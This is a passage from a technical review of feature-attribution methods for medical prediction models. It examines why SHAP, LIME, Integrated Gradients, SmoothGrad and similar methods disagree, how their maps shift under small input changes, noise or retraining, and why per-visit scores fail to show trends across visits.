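Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose one method's top three features are lactate, blood pressure and age, and another's are blood pressure, lactate and age. Only age differs in sign, raising the predicted risk in one list and lowering it in the other. Feature agreement is then 1, sign agreement is ⅔, rank agreement is ⅓ and signed rank agreement is 0. Two further measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, apply to any set of features the user picks. A report of "good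 agreement" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure and *k*.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on criminal-justice records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP scored regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, scored pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. These results suggest that methods may also disagree on medical scans, although none of the data were medical.

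They also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in two thirds of the cases that included it. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. Of 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, only about two proposed measuring faithfulness.

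### Different neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues' account of attribution as the fitting of a linear model explains much of this. In their notation, ξ is a random alteration of the patient's data *x*<sub>0</sub>, drawn from a neighbourhood *Z*, and the explanation is the linear model *g* that solves

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

where ℓ measures the error. The table gives *Z* and ℓ for each method:

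| Method | Altered copies of the patient's data | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes to all values | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes to all values | Slope |
| Integrated Gradients | All values shrunk towards zero by one random factor | Slope |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Output |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, copies nearer the original count more | Output |
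| SHAP (sampling version) | Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |

In the alarm example, the gradient's neighbourhood lies entirely on the flat part of the function, while half of the neighbourhood for Integrated Gradients lies on the slope. LIME can resemble either method, depending on how it weights the copies. If all four combinations of present and absent tests have equal weight, its coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. If each absent test multiplies a copy's weight by 0.1, both coefficients fall to about 0.09, because the only copy in which the alarm is off then has very little weight.

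Han and colleagues add what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. It uses the linear approximation to the model whose largest error over all possible inputs is smallest, and *d* denotes that error. Any linear explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least *d* in some other neighbourhood. For the alarm, with test results between 0 and 1 and error measured as an absolute difference, *d* is 0.25. The theorem holds because every linear explanation is off by at least *d* at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood around that input. This rules out a universally best explanation, but it does not show that the neighbourhood contains any realistic patients. If the model is itself linear, *d* is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any error.

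Methods can disagree even about a linear model. If a risk score is 2 × lactate + 0.1 × heart rate, and a patient has a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 120, the gradient ranks lactate first because a one-unit increase adds 2 to the score, compared with 0.1 for heart rate. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero instead divides the total score between the inputs, giving 6 to lactate and 12 to heart rate, so it ranks heart rate first. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, which recover a linear model's coefficients. Recovering the coefficients is a reasonable sanity check but a weak basis for choosing a method, since hardly anyone needs an attribution map for a linear model, and a doctor may well want to know each input's share of the score.

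Their experiments show that tests of explanations also depend on a neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs used in the test. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics, altered the variables that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when those variables were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added instead.

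### What a score cannot reveal

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a question doctors are likely to ask: would the predicted risk go up or down if this value changed somewhat? The core of the argument needs only one feature. Suppose a blood test has a baseline value of 0, this patient's value is 2, and there are two candidate models:

- Model A rises steadily, *f(x)* = *x*/4.
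- Model B rises as *f(x)* = *x* up to *x* = 1 and then falls as *f(x)* = 1.5 − *x*/2.

Both models predict a risk of 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for the patient. Any method whose scores add up to the difference between those predictions must give the test 0.5 under both models, because the test is the only feature. But lowering the test value slightly would lower the risk under model A and raise it under model B, so nobody can tell from the score which way the risk would move. The same problem occurs with many features if the method also satisfies linearity, because each feature in a model that adds up separate effects then gets the score it would get alone.

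The theorem puts this in terms familiar from diagnostic testing. Someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the patient, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each behaviour, in the worst case over all models that show it. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

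A coin toss does equally well. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine the given behaviour near the patient with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model. It also gives its own proof that attribution fails on much simpler functions containing one group of correlated features. Calling the result unsurprising understates the theorem, because model B has only two straight pieces and so is not highly non-linear. A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might still be informative on the models that training produces.

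Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them clinical. They trained ten networks for each, took 20 examples, varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

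The theorem still allows several approaches. For linear models all the usual methods work, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. One can also run the model many times on altered inputs and examine the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a ten-pixel watermark and a network whose output never changes faster than its input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the pixels shifts the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. At a hundredth of a second per run, that takes a little over three minutes.

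### Twelve methods on the same heartbeats

The largest medical comparison is *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), which used 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. The researchers reduced each ECG to one representative heartbeat in eight leads. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, starting each network from different random weights. All 90 networks were accurate, with a mean AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers then used twelve attribution methods to produce more than 1.5 million maps, mostly for a test set of 1,351 ECGs.

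The first experiment compared the methods on the same network and the same ECG. The maps fell only partly into families. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad produced similar maps. Most methods that compare the patient with a baseline also resembled one another, with correlations as high as 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a noise-averaged version of Integrated Gradients, but DeepLiftSHAP, from the same family, correlated at only 0.34. Multiplying the gradient by the ECG's voltage made its map less like the plain gradient's and more like those of the baseline family. Grad-CAM and its relatives mostly correlated below 0.10 even among themselves, and correlations between families were low throughout. Arends and colleagues use these correlations to measure similarity and draw no conclusion from them about which map is right.

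Maps from the same method varied across the ten training runs, with a mean correlation between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a filtered gradient, was lowest at 0.29, and SmoothGrad was highest at 0.82. The correlation differed little between diagnoses, ranging from 0.54 to 0.62. Networks that start from different weights may use different parts of the heartbeat, so some of the variation in the maps could reflect real differences between the networks.

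The third experiment replaced the trained weights of one atrial-fibrillation network with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that reflects what the network has learned should stop resembling the original as this happens. All the maps changed considerably within the first three steps, as the network's accuracy collapsed, and most ended up almost uncorrelated with the originals. But the maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (the filtered gradient mentioned above) still partly resembled the originals even with every layer randomised.

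Finally, they disturbed the parts of the ECG that each method scored highest. They replaced 1% of the data points at a time with values interpolated from the neighbours, plus some noise, until 30% were gone. If the scores are right, the AUROC should fall fast:

| Method | AUROC after disturbing 30% of the points |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
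| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad does best in two of these experiments and fails another, possibly for the same reason. Part of a SmoothGrad map may come from the shape of the heartbeat and the architecture of the network. That part would be the same after every training run and would remain when all learned weights were randomised, so SmoothGrad's high consistency would partly reflect things that don't depend on what the network learned. This is still a guess, because the randomisation covered only one network for one diagnosis, but it is reason enough not to choose SmoothGrad for its score of 0.82. Grad-CAM's 0.92 is an even weaker reason to choose that method, because the network still did well without nearly a third of the data that Grad-CAM marked as most important.

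### Medical records

Methods also disagree about tables of patient data, though here it is easy to mistake differences between models for differences between methods. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used electronic records from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia, to predict children's readmission within 30 days and an alert for deterioration in adults within eight hours. It compared the coefficients of a logistic regression, SHAP for a model made of decision trees, and Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), which passes a neural network's output back to the inputs layer by layer. The methods' lists of the top five variables, summed over all patients, overlap as follows, with the number of variables that also share a rank in brackets.

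| Pair | Readmission | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and coefficients | 3 of 5 (1) | 2 of 5 (2) |
| SHAP and DTD | 1 of 5 (1) | 2 of 5 (1) |
| Coefficients and DTD | 2 of 5 (1) | 1 of 5 (0) |

Each explanation belongs to a different model, so the table can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), a fuller study from the same group, applied both SHAP and DTD to a single network. In the first training run, the two lists shared all five variables for deterioration and three of five for readmission. When SHAP was applied to the tree model instead, its list shared four variables with DTD's for deterioration and two for readmission. Using the same model therefore removed some of the disagreement, but not all.

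Such lists average over all patients, but doctors need explanations for individual patients. At that level, the methods in the fuller study agreed on the top variable in 84% of deterioration cases, on the top two in 20%, and on the top three in under 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top variable in 55% of cases and on the top two in under 1%. These comparisons again vary the model as well as the method, so they overstate how much of the disagreement comes from the methods alone.

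Senior health administrators had suggested predictors of readmission in advance. The regression's top five included only one of them, while SHAP and DTD each included at least three, which Brankovic and colleagues found surprising. This result illustrates the danger of settling such disagreements by expert opinion. The regression's coefficients are the model itself, so the list that matched the experts' suggestions least was also the least likely to misdescribe its model.

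*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. Attributions agreed well between models of the same type but much less between different types, such as trees and linear models. If a hospital replaces a tree model with a linear one, the explanations will probably change even if the predictions don't.

Agreement between attribution methods varies widely even when they explain the same model. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME had one to four of their top five blood tests in common, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which classifies eye movements from electrical signals, reports rank correlations between SHAP and LIME of 0.72 to 0.83 for three large tree models, but only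 0.24 for a single decision tree. For diabetes records, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found no correlation above 0.11 among SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when one variable is shuffled between patients, so there was little reason to expect it to match the other two.

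### Is the disagreement harmless?

In their fuller study, Brankovic and colleagues argue that inconsistent explanations imply that at least some are incorrect. The alarm is a counterexample. Sarpong and Commey take nearly the opposite view. They call the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct "usually ill-posed", because the methods rest on different assumptions and the user has to choose between them. *XALIGN* (2026) goes further and treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. The alarm supports this view, since a gradient of 0 beside an Integrated Gradients score of 0.5 shows that the output has levelled off, and an occlusion score of 0 beside a Shapley value of 0.5 shows that the tests are redundant.

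This works because all the scores are exact and it is clear what each one measures. Neither is guaranteed with real models. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on hospital records, using three kinds of model to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis. They removed the variables that each method scored high, or those it scored low, and measured how far the prediction dropped. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did better than randomly assigned scores in all nine combinations of model and task. LIME and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a baseline) each did worse than random scores in three.

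Han and colleagues found that removal tests favour methods built on removal, but this can't explain LIME's poor result, because LIME is itself built on removal. Fan and colleagues gave it only 200 altered copies per patient, which is probably too few for long records, so its scores may have been mostly sampling noise. When a LIME map is mostly noise, its disagreement with a SHAP map isn't evidence about redundant tests or anything else in the model. Similarly, the part of a SmoothGrad map that remains when every weight is randomised can't reflect what the network learned.

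Even exact scores can mislead a reader who uses them to answer the wrong question. In model B, where the predicted risk is falling at the patient's value, the gradient is −0.5 and Integrated Gradients gives +0.5. Both are correct, because the patient's value puts the risk above the baseline, but a slightly higher value would lower the risk. A doctor who concluded from the +0.5 that a slightly lower value would lower the prediction would be wrong about the model, and the map would not reveal the mistake.

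Attribution scores can mislead even when different methods agree. Suppose a laboratory analyser adds a varying error to every result and a sensor records the error. A good model subtracts the sensor reading from the result, although the reading by itself has no association with any disease. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give such variables nonzero scores. These scores describe the model correctly, since it does use the sensor reading. But a doctor who read them as evidence that the reading is a risk factor would be misled.

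The reply that different methods answer different questions therefore holds only if the user chooses the question before seeing the maps, the method computes the answer to that question, and the computation is accurate enough for the model at hand. A doctor who wants to know whether the alarm would have gone off if one test had been negative needs occlusion, not the 0.5 from the Shapley calculation. For a question that specific, it is even easier to enter the negative result and run the model again.

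## Does an explanation stay the same when the input, the sampling or the training run changes slightly?

The same method can give different maps for the same patient if the input changes slightly, as when a hospital compresses an image before storing it. The map can also change when the method draws a new set of random copies of the input, or when the hospital retrains the model from new random weights, even if the new model is about as accurate as the old one. The prediction can stay the same in all three cases while the highlighted region changes, which matters if a doctor has planned a biopsy around that region.

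### A change too small to see

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a photograph that kept the predicted class but changed the attribution map as much as possible. In one case, they shifted the highlight from a truck to the cloud above it. They also raised or lowered each pixel at random by 8 brightness levels out of 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This measure is strict, because a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as lost.

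In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered pictures to produce attribution maps they had chosen in advance. They made the map for a picture of a dog match that of a cat, and made another picture's map spell out a sentence announcing the manipulation. This worked for all six attribution methods they tried, and the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

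A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network scores a chest X-ray by the more suspicious of two spots:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

The model outputs the larger of the two spots' measurements. When the spots measure 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If each measurement changes by 0.01, to 0.99 and 1.00, the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is now 0 for the first spot and 1 for the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero flips in the same way, because the spot that is larger in the input is also larger along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values change only slightly, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505.

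The inputs with an output of exactly 1 form a contour, like a line of equal height on a hiking map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. This contour has a square corner at (1, 1), and the tiny change went round the corner. Dombrowski and colleagues turn the picture into a bound. Let *n* be the gradient scaled to length 1, *p* and *p*<sub>0</sub> two images with the same output, and *d* the distance between them along the contour. Then

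$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the sharpest curvature of the contour nearby and *C* depends on the network's weights. The number β describes how abruptly the network's units switch on. Most image networks use units that output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, which corresponds to an infinite β and puts kinks in the contours. The bound limits how far a map can move and does not predict that it will move that far.

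Explanations also tend to be easier to attack when the input is larger. For a single unit with weights *w*, Ghorbani and colleagues show that the relative change in the scores is proportional to *w* · δ, where δ is the change to the image. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the worst direction, this product equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If *w* has length 1 and is spread evenly over *d* pixels, that is ε√*d*, or 224ε for a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels and almost 6,000ε for the 35.7 million voxels of a BraTS scan. The effect of random noise doesn't grow this way, because its contributions mostly cancel. A single unit can't show how a map changes, because all its scores change by the same factor and the rescaled colours stay the same. But the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than full-size photographs in the experiments, which agrees with the trend.

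In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network for handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's constants so that the network's output for every digit stayed the same. The plain gradient also stayed the same, but gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps.

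Body temperature is a medical example of the same problem. If a risk score rises by 0.1 per degree, gradient × input attributes 3.9 to a temperature of 39 °C, but 31.2 to the same temperature recorded as 312.15 kelvin. Integrated Gradients with a healthy baseline of 37 °C attributes 0.2 on either scale, as long as the baseline is converted too. The error therefore comes from treating zero as neutral, which on the shifted digits meant comparing with a white image instead of a black one.

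### Medical images under noise

The largest recent test on medical images is by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They used skin photographs, chest X-rays of children and retinal scans, with eight networks and ten attribution methods. For the attack they altered 100 images per method, changing no pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255 and keeping the predicted class. For natural noise they lowered the contrast, compressed the images as JPEGs or added speckle. They compared the maps before and after by structural similarity (SSIM), which looks at local brightness, contrast and pattern and runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). These are the results for one network, ResNet-50, on the skin images:

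| Method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| *Network's accuracy* | *0.91* | *0.90* | *0.77* | *0.73* |

Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM. The plain gradient scored only 0.29 under attack and 0.36 with lower contrast, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.28 and 0.52. The contrast column is the fairest test of natural noise because the network was about as accurate on the low-contrast images as on clean ones. The network made many more mistakes with JPEG compression and speckle, so some of those maps should have changed.

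Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks. But its scores are oddly similar across perturbations. An attack designed to disrupt the map did no more damage than a slight loss of contrast, and for another network, ConvNeXt, all four values lie between 0.81 and 0.82. SmoothGrad uses random noise, so two maps of the same unaltered image also differ somewhat. Much of the gap between 0.62 and 1 may come from that noise. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of each clean image, made with different noise, would show how much.

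How stable a method appears also depends on how its maps are compared. Repetto and colleagues devised a second measure that blurs each map over 3 × 3 pixels before comparing, to tolerate slight shifts in the highlights. By this measure, the plain gradient's agreement under attack was 0.75, close to SmoothGrad's 0.78, because it still highlights broadly the same region even when individual pixels change. Some methods are not fragile. For example, AttnLRP, which passes the output back through the layers of a transformer, scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on retinal scans under attack for all four transformers they tried.

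In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays to change the saliency maps of two networks trained on CheXpert. The changes shifted the highlight towards an arbitrary square in the top right corner, while the AUROC stayed at 0.88. The new maps resembled the square (SSIM of at least 0.82 for every method except Grad-CAM, at 0.65) more than they resembled the original maps (at most 0.51). Two radiologists then tried to pick out the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs. The first was right in 23% of pairs and the second in 45%. Guessing would have got 50%, so neither result is evidence that they could see the changes, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second did better because of longer experience.

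### Too many cells and too few samples

LIME and KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) can give different scores for the same patient record and model, because each run fits its linear model to a new set of randomly altered copies of the record. This hardly matters for a small table. But for the intensive-care record in the first section, 2,000 copies give only 2,000 equations for 465,696 unknown scores, and infinitely many sets of scores satisfy all of them.

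An example with three cells and two copies shows the consequences. The first copy keeps cells 1 and 2, the second keeps cells 2 and 3, and the output is 0.6 for both. The scores (0, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) all fit perfectly, so the software needs an extra rule to choose among them. A rule that minimizes the number of non-zero scores picks the first set, while one that minimizes the sum of the squared scores picks the last. If the model actually adds 0.6 for cell 1 and 0.6 for cell 3, and ignores cell 2, both rules give the highest score to the cell the model ignores.

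Suppose instead that the model uses only cell 2, and that a second run happens to draw one sample that keeps cells 1 and 2 and another that keeps cells 1 and 3. The model outputs 0.6 for the first sample and 0 for the second, and the small-squares rule now gives the three cells scores of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. Cell 3 appeared to raise the risk before and now appears to lower it, although the model never used it.

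At full size, the damage depends on how many cells matter. Take a model that adds up *K* equal effects, let each copy keep every cell with probability one half, and apply the small-squares rule to *n* copies. A relevant cell's score then exceeds the random scatter by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{n/K}$$

With 2,000 copies and one relevant cell, the factor is 45 and the cell stands out. With 1,000 relevant cells, the factor is only 1.4. Chance alone pushes more than a thousand of the 465,696 cells beyond three times the scatter, so about 95% of the top 1,000 would be cells the model ignores, and a second run would produce an almost entirely different list. A rule that favours few non-zero scores works better when few cells matter, but it assumes that few do, which is something the map is supposed to show.

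More copies would help, but having as many equations as unknowns takes one model run per cell. That is well over an hour of computing, while the network makes a new prediction every five minutes. Grouping the cells is more practical. One group per variable leaves 231 scores to estimate, so 2,000 copies provide nearly nine per score. Grouping by both variable and hour leaves 38,808 scores, which is still far too many for 2,000 copies.

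The grouping also determines what the map can show. If high lactate in the last two hours raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and normal lactate earlier in the week lowers it by 0.3, a single score for lactate would be 0. Grouping all variables by time might highlight the last two hours but would not show that lactate was the reason. Both maps could still be stable from run to run.

Many programs let the user fix the random seed so that they draw the same copies every time. This makes the map repeat exactly but doesn't make it more accurate. Running the method several times with different seeds, on the same patient and model, is an easy way to see how much of the map is noise.

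### Training the same network twice

In radiology, the standard early study is by Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax on 10,675 chest X-rays and pneumonia on 14,863, and compared eight methods. Repeatability was the similarity between maps from two separately trained copies of one architecture, InceptionV3. Reproducibility was the similarity between InceptionV3 and a different architecture, DenseNet121. The table gives the SSIM for the best and worst methods:

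| | Best method | Worst method | Network trained on outlines or boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, repeatability | 0.64 (XRAI) | 0.18 (SmoothGrad) | 0.98 |
| Pneumothorax, reproducibility | 0.49 (XRAI) | 0.17 (plain gradient) | – |
| Pneumonia, repeatability | 0.84 (XRAI) | 0.27 (SmoothGrad) | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia, reproducibility | 0.75 (XRAI) | 0.18 (SmoothGrad) | – |

XRAI sums Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of an image, which probably helps its maps agree. But when Arun and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random ones, XRAI's maps stayed too similar to the originals. Some of its repeatability must therefore come from the image and how XRAI divides it into regions. SmoothGrad's last place is surprising because Arends and colleagues found it the most consistent method across training runs in the ECG study, so a method's ranking on one kind of data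 is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

The last column sets a harsh standard because Arun and colleagues trained those networks on radiologists' outlines or boxes. This gave both copies the same target to reproduce, whereas nothing in a classifier's training pushes two copies to use the same pixels. Arun and colleagues concede that no rule requires explanations to match across models and call robustness an ideal trait. The study also compared only two copies of one architecture, which is too few to show how widely maps vary over many training runs.

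Later work has mostly confirmed the variation. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the same kind of criteria to X-rays of bones and joints, and no method met all four. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models from a Rashomon set, a collection of models with nearly the best accuracy. For each pair of models that predict the same class for the same input, it measures how many of the top-scored features they share. Varying only the starting weights produced fewer near-optimal models than other sources of randomness did, yet those models often had markedly different maps. Allowing less accurate models into the set made little difference to the agreement, so selecting models more strictly by accuracy would probably not make their explanations converge.

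Coarser summaries of attribution can stay stable even when individual maps vary. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their attribution and correlates the rankings of differently trained models. These correlations were stable across training seeds. That may be enough for an engineer looking for a shortcut in a model, but a doctor needs the map for an individual patient to be stable.

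### An unstable map or an unstable model?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves give the best defence of the maps. The gradient measures how the network responds to tiny changes around one particular image. The perturbed image is a different image, and the gradient correctly measures the response there. If the two maps differ, the network is fragile and the method is working correctly.

The defence works for the two spots on the X-ray, because the output follows the first spot at (1.00, 0.99) and the second at (0.99, 1.00). It also works for retraining. Suppose two blood tests always give the same result, and one training run produces *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub> while the next produces *f* = *x*<sub>2</sub>. The two models make identical predictions, but for a patient with two results of 1, the faithful attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. A method that gave (0.5,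 0.5) both times would be stable but wrong about both models. Those attributions would be right only if the hospital averaged the two models' predictions.

Stability can't be used to measure faithfulness, because a method that returned the same picture for every patient would pass any stability test. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) proposes robustness as a substitute measure of clinical relevance, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on three networks, using ordinary photographs and ten medical datasets. The methods scored similarly on one measure of faithfulness, but their sensitivity to small input changes differed by almost a factor of ten, and a good result on either measure did not imply a good result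 on the other.

To find out where a difference comes from, one can vary one thing at a time. Train several models, explain each several times with different random seeds, and split the variance of a score φ:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\phi\mid\text{model})\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid\text{model}]\big)$$

The first term is the variation between repeated explanations of the same model, which comes entirely from the explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared this with the variation from retraining, using data from online courses with five training seeds and five explanation seeds. Retraining changed the scores a lot, and repeating the explanation changed them much less. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) separates the two sources by using SHAP on logistic regression,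 where the calculation has no random element, so all variation must come from the models. LIME, by contrast, adds some variance of its own.

The second term needs another check because a method can respond to real differences between models and still get them wrong. Suppose two training runs give lactate scores of 0.4 and 0.1, relative to a normal value. If we replace the patient's lactate with the normal value and the predicted risks fall by 0.4 and 0.1, the difference in scores reflects a real difference between the models. If both risks fall by 0.25, the models respond to lactate in the same way and the scores are wrong. The same check works before and after a small change to the input. In the two-spot example, deleting the whole first spot lowers the output by 0.01 before the change and by nothing after it, so the effect of deleting it barely changes even though the gradient flips.

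Zhang and colleagues propose measuring this problem by the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map. Besides changing maps while holding the prediction constant, they altered X-rays to flip the prediction while keeping the map largely unchanged. In one example, the predicted probability of a partly collapsed lung fell from 67% to 2%. Over the whole test set, the AUROC dropped from 0.88 to 0.01, while the maps kept an average SSIM of at least 0.76 with the originals. The correlation never exceeded 0.25. Images altered using their own networks also lowered the AUROC of a company's prototype by 8.6% and hardly changed its maps, although the researchers had no access to the prototype's weights.

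These results are alarming for anyone who uses a map to catch wrong predictions, but they are less clear evidence that the methods are faulty. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every patient, whatever the prediction, and is still correct. Integrated Gradients scores must add up to the new output, but rescaling the colours can hide the change. When an attack holds the prediction constant, there is almost no change in prediction for the map to correlate with, so a low correlation is partly due to the test itself.

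### What smoothing gains and hides

Attribution maps can change abruptly where the contours of the network's output have sharp corners, so Dombrowski and colleagues smooth those corners. They use the original network for the prediction but compute the map from a copy whose units switch on gradually, with the smoothing parameter β set to about 1. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less effective. SmoothGrad has a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

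For the two spots, the smoothed gradient of the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)}}$$

With β = 10, the scores go from 0.525 and 0.475 to 0.475 and 0.525 when the spots trade places, so they no longer jump. A doctor would learn that both spots are about equally suspicious, which is more useful than either of the original maps. But smoothing can also mislead. If a patient's spots measure 1 and 0, the network's output depends only on the first, and a slight change to the second has no effect. With β = 1, the second spot still gets a score of 0.27, against 0.73 for the first, because the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

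Kindermans and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad inherits the errors of whatever method it averages. With a badly chosen baseline, it still gave different maps for the two equivalent digit networks. Its benefits also depend on the architecture. When Kowsar and colleagues ranked methods over all their measures and datasets, SmoothGrad came first for ResNet-50 but near the bottom for a vision transformer.

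A hospital deciding whether to buy a model has reason to look at the unsmoothed maps as well. If an invisible change to the image makes the network switch from one part of the lung to another, its predictions may be fragile in ways that the test images did not reveal, and a smoothed map would hide the switch.

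## Can scores for single time points show a trend, a rhythm or a change between visits?

An attribution map of a patient's record scores each measurement, but doctors often look for patterns across several measurements, such as a rise in creatinine or a slowed brain rhythm. Models can pick up such patterns too. These patterns are hard to show in an attribution map even when the model reads the whole sequence and predicts once, which is simpler to explain than a prediction that changes at every time step.

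### A rise between two visits

Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less well. Suppose a model scores kidney risk from the creatinine at two visits, in mg/dL, as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=10\,(x_2-x_1)$$

The baseline is (1.0, 1.0), which represents a healthy patient with no change and gives an output of 0. Integrated Gradients gives the first visit a score of −10(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1.0) and the second a score of 10(*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1.0). Occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores with this baseline because the model is linear.

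| Patient | Creatinine | Output | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, then 1.8 | 8 | 0 and 8 |
| B | 1.8, then 2.6 | 8 | −8 and 16 |
| C | 2.6, then 2.6 | 0 | −16 and 16 |

Patients A and B have the same rise and the same risk score, but their maps differ. A doctor could conclude from B's map that the abnormal result at the first visit was reassuring. It was reassuring only in the sense that a higher starting value makes the rise smaller, which few readers would work out from a blue cell. Patient C has no rise and a score of zero, but C's map has the strongest colours of the three.

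All six attributions are exact, the methods agree, and a small change in creatinine changes the scores only slightly. The map is still hard to use because each cell scores a single visit, and no cell represents the rise in creatinine across visits.

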